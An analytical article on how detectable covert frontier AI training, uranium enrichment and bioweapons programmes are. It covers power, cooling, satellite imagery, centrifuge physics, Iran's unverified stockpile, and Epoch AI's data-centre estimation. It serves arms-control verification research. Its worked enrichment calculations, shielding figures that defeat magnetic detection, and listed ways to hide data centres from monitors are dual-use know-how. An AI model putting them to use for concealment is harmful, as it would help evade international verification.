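# How visible secret AI, biological and nuclear weapons projects are

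## What a secret project leaves to be seen

Frontier AI training, uranium enrichment and biological weapons work are all things that governments may want to limit and somebody may want to do in secret, but they differ greatly in physical scale. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 AI processors draws about 130 megawatts of electricity (Scher and Thiergart, 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*). A plant with 1,000 gas centrifuges, which can enrich enough uranium for roughly one bomb a year, draws an estimated 200 kilowatts (Habib, 2007, *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*). The AI cluster uses about 650 times as much. A laboratory that grows a dangerous bacterium can run on the same incubators, freezers and fans as a hospital laboratory, so its electricity use would not distinguish it.

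Electricity use is only one sign of a secret project. Projects also buy equipment, occupy buildings, employ people and sometimes release traces into air or water, so one that uses hardly any power may still stand out by what it buys or whom it hires. The Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised the US Congress on technical matters, wrote in *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993) that controlling such weapons depends on how hard they are to make and how easy the programmes are to detect.

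### What each project does

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, two forms, or isotopes, of the same element. Only uranium-235 can sustain the chain reaction that a bomb needs, and enriching uranium means raising its share. Because the isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, most enrichment methods exploit the small difference in their mass. A gas centrifuge spins a gaseous uranium compound at very high speed, which pushes the slightly heavier molecules towards the wall. One machine separates only a little, so operators connect many in a cascade, in which each stage passes its richer output up to the next and its poorer output back down. Most power reactors run on uranium with 2 to 5% uranium-235, while weapons call for more than 80%, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993). The International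 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna-based body that inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as its planning figure for a possible bomb. Wood, Glaser and Kemp's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008) calls producing fissile material, which can sustain a chain reaction, the hardest step in building a weapon, so monitors concentrate on it. A state can also make plutonium in a reactor and extract it from the spent fuel, which the Office of Technology Assessment thought easier to detect than a small enrichment plant.

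Training an AI model means adjusting the numbers inside it, often many billions of them, until its output fits a huge body of text, images or other data. "Frontier" models are the most capable of their day. Developers measure the computation used in training in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10²⁵ FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. To finish in months, a developer splits the work among thousands of specialised chips, which alternate between computing briefly and exchanging results. The result is a file, which the developer can copy. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) names chips, data and algorithms as the crucial inputs and argues that chips are the easiest to control because they are physical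 objects. But a chip's appearance does not reveal whether the model on it will translate letters or help somebody attack a power grid.

A biological weapons project produces a toxin or a living agent, such as a bacterium or virus, and a means of spreading it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans such weapons, but whether it bans a particular agent depends on the purpose. Article I forbids agents in types and quantities that no protective or peaceful use can justify. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* notes that the word "research" does not appear in the article, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought that the impossibility of banning research had weakened the treaty from the start. A vaccine maker may lawfully keep the same organism as a weapons team. Quantity is also a weak guide to purpose, since the owner of a small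 sample can grow it into a large stock when they want one.

Experts disagree about how hard it is to make biological weapons. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, judged after the Gulf War of 1991 that a country could make them cheaply in fairly modest facilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Biological Weapons*, a primer for US legislators, reports the view of some experts that producing and using them is much harder than people often suppose. Both views may be right, because a project in a modest building gives outsiders less to see but still needs skilled people.

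### Footprint and signature

A project's footprint is all the power, equipment, materials, floor space, people and money it needs. Its signature is anything an outside observer can measure that distinguishes the project from other activity. People often confuse the two because they assume that a big project is easy to detect.

A steady load of 10 megawatts is far too large for an electricity company to overlook, but it does not identify an AI project. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this load with other heavy users of power that run around the clock, including several hundred to more than a thousand conventional data centres worldwide, 137 known cryptocurrency mines in the United States, and smelters, paper mills and chemical works. Heat is similarly ambiguous as a sign of a nuclear project. The Office of Technology Assessment called it a "nonspecific signature",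 most useful for noticing when a plant already known to monitors starts up or stops.

A small project can also leave a distinctive trace. Plants that extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel may be modest in size and power demand, but they release krypton-85, a radioactive gas whose presence few other activities would explain. Measurements at an American plant suggested that instruments might detect the gas 10 kilometres or more away, even from a small facility.

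An ordinary object can become a signature when it appears in an unusual setting. In the United States, 43% of very large commercial buildings have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a row of cooling towers beside a building of 2,000 square metres is therefore odd. It suggests that something inside is producing far more heat than offices or shops would. Surroundings can also hide a signature. The Office of Technology Assessment expected overhead infrared sensors to easily find an undeclared reactor producing 40 to 50 megawatts of heat, provided that it was above ground and away from heavy industry.

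Distance also affects whether a project can be detected, and is sometimes the deciding factor. The motors that spin centrifuges emit a weak magnetic field at a characteristic frequency. Habib calculated that a detector could pick out the field of 1,000 unshielded machines from the background created by lightning at a maximum of one to two kilometres. Ten millimetres of aluminium around each motor cut that range to about 150 metres at best, and fifty millimetres cut it to less than ten metres. These figures come from a model that Habib checked against a small computer fan, but it is basic physics that the field weakens with the cube of distance, so even a much better detector would gain little range.

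AI training leaves a comparable mark in its power draw, which rises and falls about once a second as the chips alternate between computing and exchanging results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models what a meter outside the operator's control would record and concludes that such a meter can detect training in which the chips work in step. The paper also estimates that, in small-scale training, an operator who varied the work enough to defeat the detector needed 93 to 267% more computing to reach the same result. So a 10-megawatt load that a utility's billing records don't identify as AI training may show a distinctive pattern in finer measurements, but only if someone has already installed a meter at the site that can take them.

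### Signals and the people who can collect them

The main signals of a secret project are its power use and heat, purchases, buildings, staff, and environmental traces. The methods for collecting these signals differ in what they can detect and whose permission they need. National technical means are the satellites, signals interception and other sensing methods that a state uses without the other side's consent. Wasil and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include whistleblowers, customs data and financial records. They contrast all of these with inspections, which the host must allow, and with reporting devices inside chips, which require rules for the hardware.

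An electricity company can read a customer's consumption off the meter. A foreign government usually cannot ask for that figure, but it may steal the grid data or look for waste heat with an infrared satellite. Wasil and colleagues list some countermeasures, such as putting the data centre inside a power station or pumping its heat into a large body of water. An operator might also stay off the grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers deliver up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough to power the 130-megawatt cluster.

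Purchases leave records with suppliers, customs offices and banks. A sudden rise in imports of AI chips, well beyond what a region's known data centres could use, would need explaining, as would orders for the special steel used in some centrifuges. Much of the relevant equipment is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and weapons uses, so one vacuum furnace proves very little. The Office of Technology Assessment gave more weight to a set of these items arriving together. Inspectors in Iraq found machine tools, furnaces and presses that the country had bought through a vast network of foreign suppliers and front companies to hide this pattern.

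Satellite images show the outside of buildings, along with any guards or fences that seem excessive for an ordinary factory. They can also show digging, but Scher and Thiergart warn that such methods may not distinguish an underground data centre from other underground construction. Inspectors can look inside if the host lets them in. The IAEA compares the plans of nuclear plants with what its inspectors find on site, and Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose the same check for data centres, to detect hidden rooms built for undeclared chips. They also propose asking suppliers of other specialised data-centre components for their records.

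Staff can explain what the work is for, which camera images can't show. Even without a defector, outsiders may notice that a country's nuclear scientists have stopped publishing or that the government has called trained specialists home from abroad. Some clues are very weak, such as physics graduate students going abroad, which they do for all kinds of reasons. An employee who wants to report a secret project may also be unable to reach anyone outside it, and Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews as a partial remedy. The obvious way for a project to lower the risk of exposure by staff is to employ fewer people.

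Environmental sampling means collecting dust, air, water or swipes from surfaces and analysing them for traces of an activity. A speck of uranium with an unnatural share of uranium-235 is strong evidence of enrichment, wherever it came from. But such specks are hard to collect from outside a centrifuge plant, because its pipes and machines run below atmospheric pressure, so air leaks in and very little uranium leaks out. AI training releases heat but leaves no equivalent chemical trace of what the chips were computing.

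### Finding a site, learning its purpose and ruling out others

Discussions of monitoring often conflate three tasks: finding a site, determining its purpose, and showing that no hidden site exists. Success at one can be weak evidence of success at the others.

Satellite images are more useful for studying a known enrichment plant than for finding a secret one. Analysts who already knew the location of Pakistan's Kahuta plant could identify its production areas and estimate the scale of the work from images with a resolution of one metre. But a hall of 500 square metres looks like many other industrial buildings, and Habib writes that an opposition group had to identify the location of Iran's plant at Natanz.

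Observers may know about a site for years without knowing its purpose. *Biological Weapons*, an encyclopedia entry, lists eleven governments that observers have linked with the spread of such weapons, but says it is considerably uncertain whether their programmes are offensive or defensive. For AI, Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot reliably learn the details of one another's computing from outside, which limits what satellites and spies can contribute. They propose cooperative verification, in which the inspected state helps prove what its chips have done. This can work for a data centre that the state has admitted to owning.

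Routine inspections do not cover undeclared facilities, which are sites whose owners have not reported them to the body or state entitled to know of them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to declare all their nuclear facilities, but, in the words of the Office of Technology Assessment, it gives inspectors no "hunting license" to verify that there are no others. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection if it had grounds for suspicion. It first tried this in early 1993 with North Korea, which refused. The agency later gained wider rights of access in states that accept its Additional Protocol of 1997, but it still has to identify a suspect building before it can ask to visit it.

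Searchers can prove that a secret project exists by confirming one site, but they cannot rule one out by finding empty buildings, however many they check. An unsuccessful search is stronger evidence that there is no project if few places could have held one and the searchers would probably have recognised it. A smaller project could fit in more places and is harder to recognise, and each extra place to check adds another chance of a false alarm. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that, for agreements that control AI chips, the search for hidden capacity would fail before the tracking of new chips or the supervision of known ones. They note that a load of 100 kilowatts is similar to those of millions of mid-size commercial electricity customers.

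Where a project depends on something that few factories make, monitors can instead estimate how much could be hidden by subtracting what they can trace from the total made. Koopmanschap and Barten do this for AI chips with figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres locates only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but the group could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and monitors can calculate it without searching any buildings. The limit is still ten times the size of the cluster that draws 130 megawatts, and knowing which company owns a chip does not reveal which building it is in. Nuclear inspectors do similar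 sums with uranium, comparing what a plant received with what it produced and still holds. The method fails for pathogens, because a stock can grow from a sample too small to appear in anyone's accounts.

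## Uranium enrichment and how its plants have shrunk

The K-25 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which the United States built during the Second World War to enrich uranium, covered about 18 hectares. The plant of 1,000 centrifuges that Habib studied would cover about 500 square metres, roughly two tennis courts, and could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb a year. K-25 had a far larger output, so the two areas are not directly comparable, but better machines have made plants much smaller for the same work. A hidden plant can be smaller still if its operators start with uranium that another plant has already enriched.

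### Measuring the work

The weight of uranium a plant produces is a poor measure of how much enrichment work is done there. By Habib's figures, a kilogram of reactor fuel takes about 6 separative work units (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment effort, while a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% takes about 190.

A plant divides its feed into a product with more uranium-235 and a waste stream, called tails, with less. The unit rests on a "value function", which gives each kilogram of uranium a number according to how well sorted it is:

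V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

Here x is the share of uranium-235, written as a fraction. V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the uranium approaches either pure form. Physicists chose this function because it makes the work of a single machine almost independent of the mixture going through it, which is why they can rate a centrifuge at, say, 5 SWU a year. The separative work is the value of the product and tails together, minus the value of the feed:

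SWU = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F)

P, T and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms. In the textbook case, a state wants 25 kilograms of 90% uranium, starts with natural uranium at 0.711%, and leaves tails at 0.3%. All the uranium-235 in the feed must end up in the product or the tails, so the feed is about 5,456 kilograms and the tails 5,431. The values per kilogram are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying these by the masses gives 44 + 31,345 − 26,566, or about 4,820 SWU. A thousand centrifuges, each producing 5 SWU a year, would take just under a year. Habib assumed slightly richer tails of 0.32% and got 4,750 SWU.

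### Why enriched feed leaves so little to do

Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. Reactor fuel enriched to 4.4% has about 22, and uranium enriched to 60% has two for every three atoms of uranium-235. Most of the work of enrichment is therefore removing uranium-238 at the start, when there are tonnes of material to process.

The Office of Technology Assessment wrote in 1993 that feeding a plant low-enriched instead of natural uranium could easily more than double its capacity to make weapons-grade material. The gain is larger in Habib's figures. With 4.4% feed, making 25 kilograms of 90% enriched uranium takes about 1,500 SWU, or 300 machines running for a year instead of the 1,000 needed with natural uranium. If the operators waste more uranium by leaving 2% uranium-235 in the tails, about 160 machines are enough, but they then need 917 kilograms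 of feed instead of 547.

Little work remains when the starting material is already enriched to 60%. If the operators leave 20% in the tails, the same formula gives about 44 kilograms of feed and 56 SWU. That is little more than 1% of the work in the textbook case, because the other 99% went into making the 60% uranium. These are ideal figures. A real plant loses time filling its pipes, and because one centrifuge separates so little, a handful of them cannot reach 90% in a single pass, however good their annual rating. But the difference is so large that even an inefficient plant would be small.

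Theodore Postol, an American physicist, estimates in Al Jazeera's *What is uranium enrichment* that one cascade able to produce weapons-grade uranium could fit into 60 square metres, about the size of a studio flat. This is plausible, because Habib's plant has two machines per square metre, and at that density the space would hold about 120. In an ideal calculation, they could turn 60% uranium into 25 kilograms of 90% uranium in about five weeks.

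### From magnets to centrifuges

Electromagnetic separation was the first method that worked on a large scale. Machines called calutrons send a beam of electrically charged uranium through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter isotope slightly more, so the two isotopes land in different collectors. The method is simple in principle but wastes a lot of electricity. The United States used it at Oak Ridge to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and gave it up soon afterwards.

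Iraq revived electromagnetic separation in the 1980s. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that the technology for such older methods had been easier to obtain than centrifuges or diffusion equipment, which suppliers kept under tight export controls. Iraq built its main electromagnetic plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Buried cables brought in power from a substation several kilometres away, and the site had no conspicuous fence because it already lay inside a military zone. Foreign intelligence services failed to recognise the plant before the Gulf War of 1991. Inspectors uncovered the programme that summer, after a defector's account and after they photographed trucks carrying the equipment away. Tarmiya's large buildings and power supply had not guaranteed its discovery, because analysts were not expecting a method that every nuclear power had abandoned.

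Gaseous diffusion, the method used at K-25, pumps a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. Each barrier enriches the gas so little that a plant making weapons-grade uranium needs thousands of stages, each with compressors and cooling. Habib cites 1978 figures of about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU for diffusion and 100 for centrifuges. At those rates, producing the textbook case's 4,820 SWU over a year would take about 1.4 megawatts by diffusion and 55 kilowatts by centrifuge. The diffusion figure understates what a real plant would use, because a diffusion plant that small would be impractical. Real diffusion plants were enormous, and their power lines and waste heat were hard to miss.

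Habib's plant is less efficient than the 1978 average. Its machines each draw 200 watts and produce 5 SWU a year, or about 350 kilowatt-hours per SWU. They are P-2s, a Pakistani model based on an early European design, and later machines produce much more. The figures below are Habib's, except for the last column, which divides 4,800 SWU by each machine's output.

| Centrifuge | Rotor material | Speed of rotor wall | Length | SWU a year | Machines for 4,800 SWU a year |
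|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-1 (Pakistan) | Aluminium | 350 m/s | 1–2 m | 1–3 | 1,600–4,800 |
| P-2 (Pakistan) | Maraging steel | 500 m/s | 1 m | 5 | 960 |
| Russian | Carbon fibre | 700 m/s | Under 1 m | 10 | 480 |
| TC-12 (Urenco, Europe) | Carbon fibre | 700 m/s | 3–4 m | 40 | 120 |
| American | Carbon fibre | 700 m/s | 12 m | 300 | 16 |

A centrifuge's output rises with the square of its wall speed and in proportion to its length. Faster rotors need stronger materials, which few suppliers make, so monitoring those suppliers could reveal activity that satellites miss. Longer rotors are harder to keep from shaking apart. The rule explains the TC-12's advantage over the P-2 quite well but underestimates the American machine's output, some of which must come from other improvements. The last column is a guide to scale, not design, because sixteen American machines could not make a bomb's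 worth of uranium by themselves, for the reason given above about single passes.

Moving from diffusion to even a mediocre centrifuge does more to hide a plant than any later improvement. A P-2 plant produces about 10 SWU a year per square metre, already fits in an ordinary industrial building, and draws about as much power as a supermarket. Advanced machines would shrink it further, but if a searcher cannot pick out a hall of 500 square metres, one of 100 is not much harder to find. Advanced machines are also harder to make, so a state that is good at hiding buildings may still have to use older machines.

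### Looking for a centrifuge plant by its radio signal

Power use and floor area are little help in finding a P-2 plant, so the remaining signal to look for is the magnetic field of its motors. Habib used a model to estimate that 1,000 unshielded machines could be detected from one to two kilometres away. Each rotor spins about 1,000 times a second, and the motor Habib assumed runs on current alternating at about 4,000 cycles a second, far above the 50 or 60 of the public supply. Habib treated each winding as a small magnetic loop and took the background noise from measurements in Colorado and California.

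A small plant is nearly as easy to detect by the field from its motors as a large one, which is unusual among the signatures of enrichment. The motors do not run in step, so a hundred times as many produce a field only ten times as strong. Because the field fades with the cube of distance, this little more than doubles the detection range. Habib estimates that a detector could pick up 100 machines at up to 1.4 kilometres and 10,000 at up to 3.1 kilometres.

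The range is short for both, and a centimetre or more of aluminium around the motors cuts it to 150 metres or less for 1,000 machines. Habib took the thickest casing in the model, 50 millimetres, from press reports of aluminium tubes that North Korea had ordered, apparently for centrifuges. If the reports were right, a plant might be undetectable even if its builders never considered radio signals. Even wet soil weakens the field noticeably only at depths of 30 to 40 metres, so shallow burial would do little to hide a plant.

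Habib also considered other ways to pick up the signal. The electric field of 1,000 unshielded machines would be detectable from only 200 to 600 metres away. The converters that supply the unusual current might leave a trace on the power lines outside, so Habib ran a small motor from one and measured the mains about two feet away. Noise rose across the whole range of frequencies, with no peak at the motor's frequency. A test with one small motor is weak evidence about a plant, but it gives no reason for optimism about detecting one this way.

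A detector with a range of 2.1 kilometres covers about 14 square kilometres, so searching all of Iran, which has an area of about 1.65 million square kilometres, would take roughly 120,000 positions. At a range of 150 metres it would take more than 20 million. Habib concludes that long-range detection is impossible. The assumptions about the motors may be off, but doubling their size and power and cutting the noise tenfold would still leave a range of only about one kilometre for machines cased in a centimetre of aluminium. The method might help to settle suspicions about a single building if someone could carry an instrument up to its fence.

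### Natanz, Fordow and Kangson

Actual secret plants have mostly been much larger than the one in Habib's model. At Natanz, in central Iran, the two main underground halls cover about 32,000 square metres each, so together they have 128 times the model plant's floor area. Iran dug them as open pits and then roofed them over, so satellites could photograph a large construction site. Even so, the public learned the site's purpose from Iranian dissidents in 2002.

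Natanz was so big because Iran said it was for making reactor fuel. A large power reactor needs about 110,000 SWU a year, according to Habib, or nearly 23 times the work needed for the textbook bomb. Iran planned for around 50,000 centrifuges of an early type, about as many as such a reactor would require. A state that wanted only bombs would not need a plant this large.

Fordow, near the city of Qom, is closer to what a weapons programme would need. It is a former Revolutionary Guards tunnel complex inside a mountain, with two halls designed for a total of about 3,000 centrifuges, according to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear security. At the 1 to 3 SWU a year that Habib gives for each early machine, the plant could do 3,000 to 9,000 SWU a year. That is at most 8% of what one power reactor uses, but with low-enriched feed from Natanz it would be enough for at least two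 bombs. The plant's smaller size made it harder to find, but when the United States, Britain and France revealed it in September 2009, President Obama argued that its size and configuration did not fit a peaceful programme.

Kangson, just outside Pyongyang, took much longer to come to public attention. North Korea put up the main building in the early 2000s. It measures roughly 50 by 110 metres, about eleven times the area of Habib's plant and a sixth the area of one Natanz hall. American press reports named the site in 2018, and that July the journalist Ankit Panda, working with researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California, published its location. American intelligence agencies had reportedly been watching it for years, but for about a decade and a half outsiders could have looked at the building in commercial satellite images without knowing it was important.

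Experts disagreed about what the site was. The Middlebury researchers thought it was an enrichment plant, partly because of its size and the security around it. Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, argued in 2020 that it looked more like a workshop making centrifuge parts, because he could not see some of the supporting equipment he would expect at an enrichment plant. David Albright, who heads the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, also had doubts. The IAEA, whose inspectors North Korea had expelled in 2009, said only that an enrichment plant there would fit what it knew of the programme's history.

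On 13 September 2024 North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking between rows of centrifuges, without saying where he was. Analysts compared the columns, walls and proportions of the halls with satellite images of Kangson, where builders had added an annex earlier that year. In November the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the agency's board that the photographs were consistent with Kangson's main building and its annex, and the agency has since called Kangson an undeclared enrichment facility. The photographs are good evidence, but North Korea chose to release them, and without them the dispute over Kangson might well have continued, based on satellite images of roofs and parked lorries.

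### Lasers

Laser enrichment might shrink plants again. The two isotopes absorb slightly different colours of light, so a precisely tuned laser can excite atoms or molecules that contain uranium-235 while leaving the others almost untouched, which is called selective excitation. Operators then separate the excited material using a physical or chemical process that affects only that material. One pass can in principle achieve much more separation than one centrifuge, so a plant would need fewer stages, less floor space and perhaps less power.

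Some physicists object to laser enrichment because of those advantages. Francis Slakey and Linda Cohen argued in *Nature* in 2010 that governments should stop the technology before it spread, because a small and efficient plant would be too easy to hide. That year the American Physical Society asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider proliferation risk whenever it licensed an enrichment plant, but the commission later refused. Ryan Snyder's *A Proliferation Assessment of Third Generation Laser Uranium Enrichment Technology* (*Science and Global Security*, 2016) used published physics to estimate what a modern laser process could do, and warned that it might appeal to a state that wanted a covert plant.

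The main argument on the other side is that laser enrichment has proved difficult. The United States spent around two billion dollars on an earlier version and cancelled it in 1999, and no country is known to have made material for a bomb with lasers. In 2000 South Korean scientists enriched uranium by laser without telling the IAEA, which learned of it only when their government reported it in 2004. They made about 200 milligrams, enriched to around 10% on average, though some of it reached 77%. The episode supports both sides, because a few people in a laboratory went unnoticed for four years but made less than a hundred-thousandth of the amount in the textbook case.

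Satellites and power meters already fail to reveal centrifuge plants, so a laser plant half the size would not be much harder to find. The greater danger may be that lasers offer a way around the controls on centrifuge parts, because laser enrichment uses different components, many of which have civilian uses. Outsiders can't easily judge how far this is true because the important details are secret.

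The leading commercial laser process is SILEX (separation of isotopes by laser excitation), which the Australian company Silex Systems developed. Silex and the Canadian uranium producer Cameco own the licensee, Global Laser Enrichment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed a plant in North Carolina in 2012, but nobody built it. In 2025 the company applied for a licence to build a plant at Paducah, Kentucky, that would re-enrich the tails left over from an old diffusion plant, and the commission began a formal review that August. In January 2026, with the review still under way, the US Department of Energy awarded the company $28 million for further development and gave three other enrichment companies $900 million each. No laser plant anywhere was selling enriched uranium by then, so there is no operating record from which to calculate the power or floor space that a commercial plant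 needs per SWU.

### What inspectors can no longer verify in Iran

The calculations for enriched feed have become urgent because of Iran. Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. They later returned to sites that had not been bombed, but had to stop again when the United States and Israel renewed their attacks on 28 February 2026. Since then Iran has let them into only the nuclear power station at Bushehr, in June and again in September. It has not let them into any of the bombed plants since the first strikes.

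The agency's last estimate of the stockpile is for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran then had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60% and 6,024.4 kilograms enriched to as much as 5%. Inspectors had verified all but eight kilograms of the 60% material. They would normally check such material every month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify* (2026), but by November 2026 they had not seen it for more than a year. In a report that month, described in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026), Grossi wrote that the agency cannot conclude "that there has been no diversion of declared nuclear material". This does not mean it has found a diversion, and Iran denies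 that it wants a bomb.

At 44 kilograms of feed for each bomb, 440.9 kilograms is enough for ten, in line with the agency's own estimate. On the ideal figures, enriching all of it to 90% would take about 560 SWU. In early 2025 Iran had almost 16,900 centrifuges enriching uranium, with a combined capacity of about 43,800 SWU a year, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report*. That averages 2.6 SWU a year for each machine, so about 220 average machines, a little over 1% of those running, could do the enrichment in a year. Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal and build the weapons.

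The IAEA cannot say whether Iran has 220 centrifuges that nobody knows about. In February 2021, more than four years before the first strikes, it lost access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, and it cannot say how many Iran has now. Iran also stopped applying the Additional Protocol that month, which ended the agency's wider rights to visit places Iran had not declared. The agency says it can give no credible assurance about undeclared sites until Iran applies the protocol again.

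Analysts call producing weapons material at a hidden site "sneakout". Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* contrasts this with "breakout", which means producing the material as fast as possible. Even before the strikes, American intelligence agencies regarded secret sites as the main danger. Iran Watch argues that the bombing strengthened this view, because it showed that known plants are targets, and a small hidden plant is more likely to survive. The strikes destroyed or damaged most of Iran's visible capacity, but they also ended the near-daily inspections that tracked the material.

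Iran has declared one of the missing plants. On 12 June 2025 it told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing started. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex where Grossi thinks much of the 60% uranium is also stored. Satellite images have shown regular traffic at the entrance to the complex. They have also shown activity at Natanz and Fordow, but the agency says it cannot confirm the purpose of that activity without inspecting the sites.

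Inspectors have never visited Pickaxe Mountain, just south of Natanz, where Iran began tunnelling in 2020. Iran said the site would hold a centrifuge factory. According to Arab News' *Is Iran's Pickaxe Mountain beyond the reach of US bunker-busters?*, analysts put parts of it 80 to 100 metres down in granite, and some suspect it could also store enriched uranium or house an enrichment plant. Israeli intelligence has claimed that Iran moved centrifuges there in the autumn of 2025, but nobody has publicly confirmed this. The satellite evidence of digging is much firmer, and Bermudez (2026), in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, found more building work there in 2026 than in any earlier year.

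In November 2026 the Institute for Science and International Security drew attention to another underground site, near Behjatabad, about 62 kilometres from both Isfahan and Pickaxe Mountain. Visible work there had begun only in December 2025, so analysts noticed it within a year, far sooner than the public heard of Kangson. But its purpose is unclear. Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute told Cook (2026), in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*, that it could be a missile base because its tunnel entrances resemble those at other Iranian bases, but that it was too early to tell.

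Iran shows little sign of letting anyone check. In September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to refer it to the UN Security Council, but China and Russia are likely to oppose any new penalties, according to FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026). At the end of November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). He also said Iran had built its underground sites because of the threat of attack, which may be true, but building underground also hides the sites from satellites.

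## The power, chips and buildings of frontier AI training

Amazon's data centre for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capacity of 1,037 megawatts for its computers alone, about as much power as 5,000 of the centrifuge plants in Habib's model would draw. In late November 2026 it was the largest AI data centre by power that Epoch AI knew of, and nobody has tried to hide it. Most of what outsiders know about finding data centres comes from sites that companies announce, seek permits for and build openly. There is therefore good evidence on how to measure a data centre, but much weaker evidence on whether a determined government could conceal one.

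### From a news report to a number of chips

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, analysts begin with a lead, such as a company announcement, news story or social media post. They rarely start by searching satellite images at random. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land in satellite images of the area. They confirmed the find by comparing the buildings there with a known Amazon data centre in Indiana. They sometimes find other sites during a search, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres while looking for part of a Meta data centre in Ohio.

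From above, a modern AI data centre looks much like a warehouse except for the equipment around it. Cooling units with fans on top stand beside the building or on its roof, emergency diesel generators line its walls, and a nearby substation connects it to the grid. A similar building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites show when builders clear the land and put up the roofs. Analysts need commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less to count the fans.

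Permits provide some of the missing information. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so an American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, which gives the number of generators and the output of each. Companies often install enough backup power for the whole site, so the generators' total output can indicate how much power the site needs, though this is becoming less true of the largest sites.

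The next step is to work out the power from the cooling. Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, so a site needs roughly as much cooling as it uses power. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of a unit predict how much heat it can remove. The calculation is then:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

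IT power is the electricity that goes to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lights and power supplies. The peak power of the whole site is IT power multiplied by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, or by 1.4 for most others.

The analysts counted seven cooling towers at one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and used the model to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a cooling-water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to about 212 megawatts by the industry's usual conversion.

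The last step goes from power to chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overheads)

These overheads cover the rest of each server and the network between servers. Analysts can rarely see which chips are inside, so they usually infer the type from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. To compare sites that use different chips, they convert each site's total to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total computing power. One H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision Epoch AI uses for the comparison.

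The chips in a cluster of 100,000 H100s alone draw about 70 megawatts, according to Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* Epoch AI's *FAQ* says a whole data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, which implies a total of about 140 megawatts. This rough estimate is close to the 150 megawatts that Teague and colleagues give for the full cluster.

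Epoch AI warns that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice its model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. In checks so far, the errors have been smaller. In two cases Epoch obtained the actual capacity, and its estimates were almost exact. Where it had some other reference value, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118% of that value. But Epoch had tuned the model on the reference data, so these checks are weaker evidence of its accuracy than they seem. Epoch still expects about one in five of its IT power estimates to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

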